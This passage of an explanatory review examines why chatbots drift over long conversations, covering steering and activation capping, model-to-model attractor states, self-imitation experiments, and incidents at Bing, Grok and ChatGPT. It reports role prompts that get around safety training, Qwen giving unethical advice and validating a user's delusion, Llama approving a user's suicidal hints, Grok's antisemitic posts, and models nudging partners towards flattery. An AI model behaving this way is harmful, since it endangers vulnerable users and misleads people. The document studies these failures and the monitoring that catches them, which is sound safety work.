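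The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in a reply's position on the axis. Replies were more assistant-like after technical questions and requests for checklists, and less so after emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. The same messages accounted for only 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before.

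If so, much of the drift is a response to users whose messages become more emotional or philosophical, and less of it comes from the model's own earlier replies. One case study is consistent with this. Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its replies returned to the assistant range, and in half of the reruns it refused to help with a fake passport. But the analysis did not include the model's previous replies as a predictor, and the simulated users wrote their messages in response to those replies, so it can't rule out that the model's own earlier text contributes to the drift.

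Distance from the default character also doesn't reliably indicate how harmful a model's answers will be. Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models play a role for one turn and then answer a harmful question. Models further from the default character gave more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it and the demon gave much more harmful answers.

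### Activation capping

The same axis can be used to limit drift. Activation capping leaves an activation alone if it is assistant-like enough and otherwise moves it up to a minimum:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and *τ* is the minimum position. If *τ* is 10 and a token's activation is at 7, the bracket equals −3 and the formula moves the activation up by 3, to 10.

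Lu and colleagues tried several minimums and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best minimum was the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of ordinary and role-played replies. The best layers were 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. With these settings, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that used a role to get around their safety training. Scores on four tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not suffer, and some rose slightly.

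These results are a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings based on their performance on the same harmful prompts and four tests. Such prompts worked on the uncapped models 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves a lot of harmful answers. Capping may also intervene more often than its description suggests. The researchers note that the chosen minimum is about the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so many normal tokens presumably fall below it and get a small push.

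The evidence that capping prevents drift in long conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a conscious AI, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, also without capping, Llama responded approvingly when a distressed user hinted at suicide. With capping, Qwen answered the first user more cautiously, and Llama recognised the second user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

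The researchers obtained the capped replies by replaying the user's original messages. This lets the replies be compared directly, but a real user who got a more cautious answer early in the conversation might not have written the later messages.

Capping also has a drawback that none of the four tests would detect. It pulls the model towards its default character, even when the operator wants a different one. This is the right direction for a general-purpose assistant, but in a storytelling chatbot, or one that talks like a pirate, the cap might weaken the intended character as well as reduce drift.

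### Chatbots talking to each other

When two models talk, each adapts to the other, and some pairs repeatedly end up in the same kind of exchange, which researchers call an attractor state. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for milder drift in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The regions persisted when the models weren't assigned sides, so role-play alone doesn't explain them.

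They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner's region:

$$\alpha=\frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

*s_A* and *s_B* are the end points that models A and B reach when each talks with a copy of itself, and *m* is the end point A reaches when it talks with B. A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's end point, and 1 means it moved the whole way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku averaged 0.27.

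These numbers may overstate the partner's influence. Two debates by the same model on the same topic never end in exactly the same place, and because *s_A* appears in both brackets, random variation in it makes *α* positive even if the partner has no influence. The models' behaviour is better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when they talked with copies of themselves. Several other models made their partners more flattering.

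In any test where two copies of a model talk to each other, including the eight-round test from 2024, the simulated user writes much like the chatbot. This can make it hard to tell whether the chatbot is adapting to its partner or continuing its own style.

Some of the drift in such tests may come from the model losing track of who said what, rather than from what was said. When two models talk to each other in simulations, one sometimes starts to mirror the other's language and opinions, which researchers call echoing. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) relabelled the history before each reply to mark every message as coming from either the model itself or its partner, without changing the words or their order. This reduced drift in all three models they tested, and human checks found no echoing.

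### Imitation of earlier replies

Chatbots also get stuck on their own earlier answers. The clearest evidence comes from tests of accuracy rather than style. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models usually solve and revealed the details one message at a time. In one task, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the melting is mentioned has to change its answer to five hours to be correct.

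Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the user gave the request in pieces over several messages than when the user gave it all at once. Splitting the request lost little information, since models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message did 95% as well as with the original wording.

The results also became much less predictable. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Good runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100 for the same request. The gap was still around 30 points when the software always picked the most probable token, which nearly removes the variation in single replies.

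Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses partly to models that answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. Their test of reminders supports this. These are GPT-4o's scores on four of the tasks:

| How the user gives the information | Score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
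| One piece per message, then the full list at the end | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from earlier messages. It still scored 14 points lower than it did when given the same list with no earlier conversation. Forgetting can therefore explain only about half of the loss. The rest must come from something in the history that misleads the model.

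Newer models do only slightly better. Philippe Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In a second retest, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found losses of 14 to 22 points across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. To test whether the models' own replies caused the losses, they replayed the conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate only the final reply.

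On average, this change raised scores by just 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points in tasks where the model had to call software functions. They fell by 13 in programming tasks, presumably because earlier drafts contained useful code. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change fixed 51% of failed conversations but caused 15% of successful ones to fail.

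Some of those rescues would have happened anyway, because a model sometimes succeeds by luck on a second try. To account for this, the researchers also had Qwen3-14B write a new final reply in 40 selected conversations with the history intact. Replacing its earlier replies with a single word still did better, by 36 points. Longer filler worked equally well, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the history.

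Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome. But most replacements made no difference, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by deleting the oldest or the newest replies.

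Quirks of style appear to carry over from one reply to the next, as reasoning errors and invented facts do. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found this in real conversations. Replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of its answers while using about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36% of the users' messages made sense on their own.

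Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had all the details and then answer as they would have answered the complete request. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on requests given in pieces rose from 45% to 72%. The DIAL adapter also improved once its training included earlier turns, so some drift may come from training on conversations that were too short.

### Telling the causes apart

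A score that falls from turn to turn is consistent with all three causes. To separate them, researchers have to change one part of the conversation and keep the rest the same:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading instruction | Repeat the instruction late in the conversation | The history | Leins and colleagues |
| Adaptation to the user | The user's messages | The instruction and the model's earlier replies | Lu and colleagues |
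| Self-imitation | The model's earlier replies | The user's messages | Li and colleagues |

Only the test by Li and colleagues keeps the other parts of the conversation fixed. When Lu and colleagues compared therapy and coding conversations, both the users' messages and the model's earlier replies differed. A stricter test would take one finished conversation and change only the user's messages, even if some of the old replies then fit a little less well.

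If repeating an instruction stops the drift, that doesn't prove the original instruction had lost influence, because a fresh reminder might counteract any cause of drift, including an upset user or a run of bad replies. Researchers could instead replace the conversation between the instruction and the last message with neutral text of the same length. If the chatbot still disobeyed, distance alone would be enough to explain the drift.

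These causes of drift call for different remedies. A steering vector added at every token can replace an instruction whose effect has weakened. It can't remove a wrong answer from the history, so summarizing the history or starting a new conversation would work better in that case. A vector may also counter adaptation, but using it that way may be a mistake because users often want the chatbot to adapt.

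Someone who asks for a ghost story wants the chatbot to stop sounding like a consultant, and a good ghost story would probably count as drift on the Assistant Axis. In the snowball problem, the models adapted too little, because they kept an early answer after the user had given them a reason to change it. But Qwen gave in to the user with the theory about conscious AI, who insisted without giving reasons.

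A measure of distance from the first reply treats all changes alike, whether or not the conversation justified them. Liscio and colleagues found that a fixed vector kept an assistant's values from moving towards the user's, but their drift score could not show whether the assistant was resisting pressure or ignoring what the user said. Raters would need to read the user's messages and judge whether they justified a change.

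## What deployed chatbots show

Operators of public chatbots have seen the same kinds of drift with real users. Their accounts have an advantage over the experiments because nobody scripted the users' messages. But operators publish few numbers and rarely keep the faulty version running for comparison after a fix.

### A limit on the length of conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of testers. Microsoft steered it partly with a system prompt, which it called a "metaprompt". According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received this prompt with every message, along with the recent dialogue history and the top search results.

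Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Microsoft suspected this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes adopted users' tone.

Microsoft then limited each user to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February. After the fifth exchange, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the history. Clearing the history doesn't require knowing which part of it caused the problem, because it removes everything, including the parts the user wanted to keep. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast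 majority of testers found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Testers asked for longer conversations anyway. Within days, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced a limit of six turns per conversation, and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that the limit had reached 30 by 1 June.

The limit of five questions doesn't show that session length caused the trouble, because it would prevent anything that happens at question 15, whatever the cause. People who put 15 questions in a row to a search engine are unusual, and some of them were trying to provoke it. Microsoft spoke of "a handful of cases" and thought the problem with tone took a lot of prompting. It was also changing Bing daily. The limit of 30 is twice the length at which the trouble had started, so either other changes had made long sessions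 safer or Microsoft had decided to accept some risk. Sending the same provocative message at question 3 and at question 20 of an otherwise ordinary session would help separate the effect of length from that of provocation.

### An instruction to match the tone of a thread

Bing picked up its users' tone without being told to, but in July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to do so. Grok replies on the social network X when someone tags it in a post. Its dialogue history is then a public thread, which can include posts by people who never addressed Grok.

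At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software that feeds Grok added outdated instructions to its input. According to xAI, the model itself did not change. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and xAI switched off its replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day.

xAI went further than Microsoft in looking for the cause. It ran experiments, including ablations, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three passages. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced them on his blog. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that the passage about tone had led Grok to "prioritize adhering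 to prior posts in the thread", even when those posts contained hate speech.

An instruction of this kind makes the chatbot give more weight to the conversation so far, without pushing it towards any particular tone. In the belief model, it would raise *γ*, the weight of each earlier example, and leave the starting point *b* unchanged. In a thread about gardening, the effect would be harmless and perhaps pleasant, so a test on ordinary threads could easily miss the danger.

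xAI deleted the added instructions, reran the threads that had triggered the offensive replies, and introduced more monitoring and more checks before release. Its experiments are better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much each passage contributed or how much depended on the threads.

A rival explanation is that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) noted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. To measure how much the conversation history mattered, xAI could have run the posts that tagged Grok with and without the rest of the thread, under both the faulty and the corrected instructions. If xAI's account is right, the faulty instructions should produce many more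 harmful replies when the hostile thread is included.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. This behaviour comes mainly from training, so it isn't steering in the sense used so far, but a long conversation can weaken it too. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, a chatbot correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

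OpenAI's explanation was that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. The training's influence on the next reply weakens, presumably because the history contains more and more text that favours a different reply. "Degrade" is misleading if taken literally, since a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI gave no failure rates and no length at which the problem begins, so readers can't tell from its statement whether the cause is forgetting, adaptation to the user or self-imitation.

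OpenAI already used classifiers to block some replies, and it reminded users to take a break during very long sessions. About a week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It also updated ChatGPT's default model. By October it estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines on self-harm had become 65% less frequent, but because it had made several changes, we can't tell from that figure which one helped.

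OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a separate test of long conversations. The researchers based the conversations on real situations and picked those most likely to go wrong. The latest models remained over 95% reliable. Because the cases were deliberately hard, the test doesn't measure how often the models fail for ordinary users.

In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that the rate of safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate can't have been October's 95%, so the new conversations must have been harder than October's or the scoring stricter.

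The 2026 tests also changed what counts as success by including requests that look ordinary alone but mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A chatbot that kept responding in the same manner whatever the user wrote would fail them. OpenAI applied the same idea across separate chats with "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the model receives only when a serious concern arises. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

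### Long conversations in developers' own tests

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several 2026 cards cover multi-turn tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an appropriate-response rate of 94% in multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The graders had changed, with new checks for things like referral to crisis services, so these figures aren't comparable with those in older cards.

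Single-turn results don't always predict multi-turn results. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. A developer who ran only the single-turn test would have expected it to do worse in conversations too.

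The cards also contain some evidence that an instruction can still change replies that come after several messages. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test. Anthropic had found the same for Claude Opus 5 in July, when it compared the chat service with the bare model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by updating the prompt. These summaries don't break the benefit down by turn, so an operator can't use them to decide when to repeat the instruction.

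Anthropic says it runs its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies. This makes sense for comparing models, but the scores don't describe the product on claude.ai, which has a system prompt. A company that builds its own chatbot on Claude has to supply its own instructions, but it can read the ones Anthropic publishes on pages such as *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

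OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and its July card for GPT-5.6 both include mental-health tests in which simulated users try to make the model fail. Such users are at least not too cooperative, but testing with them gives little information about how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

### A steered chatbot open to the public

Unlike the cases so far, Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude is a rare public example of a chatbot steered by changing the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They turned this feature up and put the modified model on claude.ai. TestingCatalog reproduced the company's announcement, dated 23 May 2024.

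According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the chatbot recommended spending $10 on the toll to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic told visitors to expect odd behaviour and took the chatbot offline after 24 hours.

Anthropic published no measurements of how the chatbot's behavior changed over a conversation. It later explained that its method steered the user's question as well as the reply. If the demonstration worked the same way, the vector would also have changed how the model represented the rest of the history, including its own earlier remarks about the bridge. The only account of longer conversations among these sources comes from a commenter on the 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, who recalled that the chatbot often tried to change the subject and sometimes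 briefly succeeded, but that users could also get it to praise the bridge indefinitely. That would fit the idea that the history can strengthen or weaken the effect of a constant vector, but one person's recollection is very weak evidence.

The steering in the demonstration was also strong enough to make the change obvious, whereas a business would want a chatbot that is slightly warmer and otherwise normal. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 other features, mostly related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its accuracy on general knowledge at strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

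Even inside that range, the features' names were a poor guide to their effects. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself shifted them by 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that anyone deploying such a model would first need to evaluate it carefully. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions with no earlier conversation.

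The usable range may also shrink as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes misidentify a caracara, a type of falcon, as an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write simple code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The post covers only a few questions and a basic steering vector. Its author also suspects that false facts are especially hard to steer towards, so an operator who wants a cheerful tone may have a wider range to work with.

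### Who can use which control

Cost no longer explains why public examples are so rare. PPLM took minutes per reply, but DIAL's adapter runs at close to a model's normal speed. The more important limit is access. In late 2026, it looks roughly like this:

| Who | What they can change | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | Training, activations, word probabilities, system prompt, history, filters | What users write |
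| Operator running a model with open weights | The same, apart from the original training | What users write |
| Builder using an interface to a closed model | System prompt, the history sent to the model, filters, any settings the interface offers | Activations and, mostly, word probabilities |
| User | Their own messages, any choice of tone, when to start again | The operator's instructions and filters |

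Soon after limiting the number of exchanges, Microsoft gave Bing's testers a control of the last kind, letting them choose a precise, balanced or creative tone.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer steers activations in a product, because users see only text. A lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody does it. Developers have a practical reason to prefer instructions, because they can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and read exactly what they changed. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, prompting was also about as precise as feature steering.

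Builders without access to a model's activations can't use activation capping or the vectors that kept an assistant's values steady against a persuasive user. But they can often control the conversation history more than they do. Many interfaces take the whole conversation as text with each request, so a builder can repeat an instruction, summarise old replies or remove a bad one before sending the history to the model.

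### What an operator would need for predictable control

An operator first needs to know what input the model receives. xAI tested its models before connecting them to X, then tested the whole system, but an update elsewhere in the software still inserted instructions that nobody intended to use. Operators could catch many such mistakes by storing the complete input for a sample of replies and rerunning a fixed set of conversations after every change to the prompt or the software. The set should include conversations with hostile and distressed users, because an instruction to match the user's tone looks fine with friendly ones.

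The tests also have to be as long as real conversations. Microsoft remarked that its internal testing would not typically have turned up the long sessions that confused Bing. Operators can take the range of lengths from their own records, but rare failures require many long conversations. If each one fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To push this below 5%, an operator needs

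$$n\gtrsim\frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 long conversations without a failure. If only 1% of conversations are that long, as was the case for Bing conversations with 50 or more messages, a random sample would need about 300,000 conversations to include 3,000 long ones. Evaluators can use a far smaller sample if they deliberately select long conversations and report those results separately.

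Reporting short and long conversations separately matters because an average can hide the failures. Suppose 90% of conversations are short and go well 99% of the time, while the other 10% are long and go well only 60% of the time. The overall success rate is about 95%, even though two in five long conversations fail. Results should also include repeated runs of the same conversation, since these can turn out very differently, as Laban and Hayashi found. Tests on deliberately hard cases, like OpenAI's, show what failures look like but not how common they are, so an operator also needs a random sample of real conversations.

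Even expert raters disagree about which replies are good. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI reached the same conclusion in only 71% to 77% of cases. A difference in ratings between two steering strengths could easily be smaller than the disagreement between two raters.

No test covers every conversation, so operators also have to monitor conversations as they happen. Microsoft used classifiers to flag messages and replies, and Bing could then withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. A classifier that checks one message at a time will miss a request whose meaning depends on earlier messages, a problem OpenAI addressed in 2026. Operators with access to a model's activations could also track a measure such as the Assistant Axis from reply to reply, but builders using a closed model can monitor only the text.

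Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the problem it detects is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. A classifier that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would find 495 of the 500 but also flag nearly 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. An operator who ended the conversation at every flag would mostly cut off people who had shown no signs of suicidal thoughts. Milder responses, such as repeating an instruction, turning down the steering or passing the next reply to a more careful model, make more sense because they do little harm when the alarm is false.
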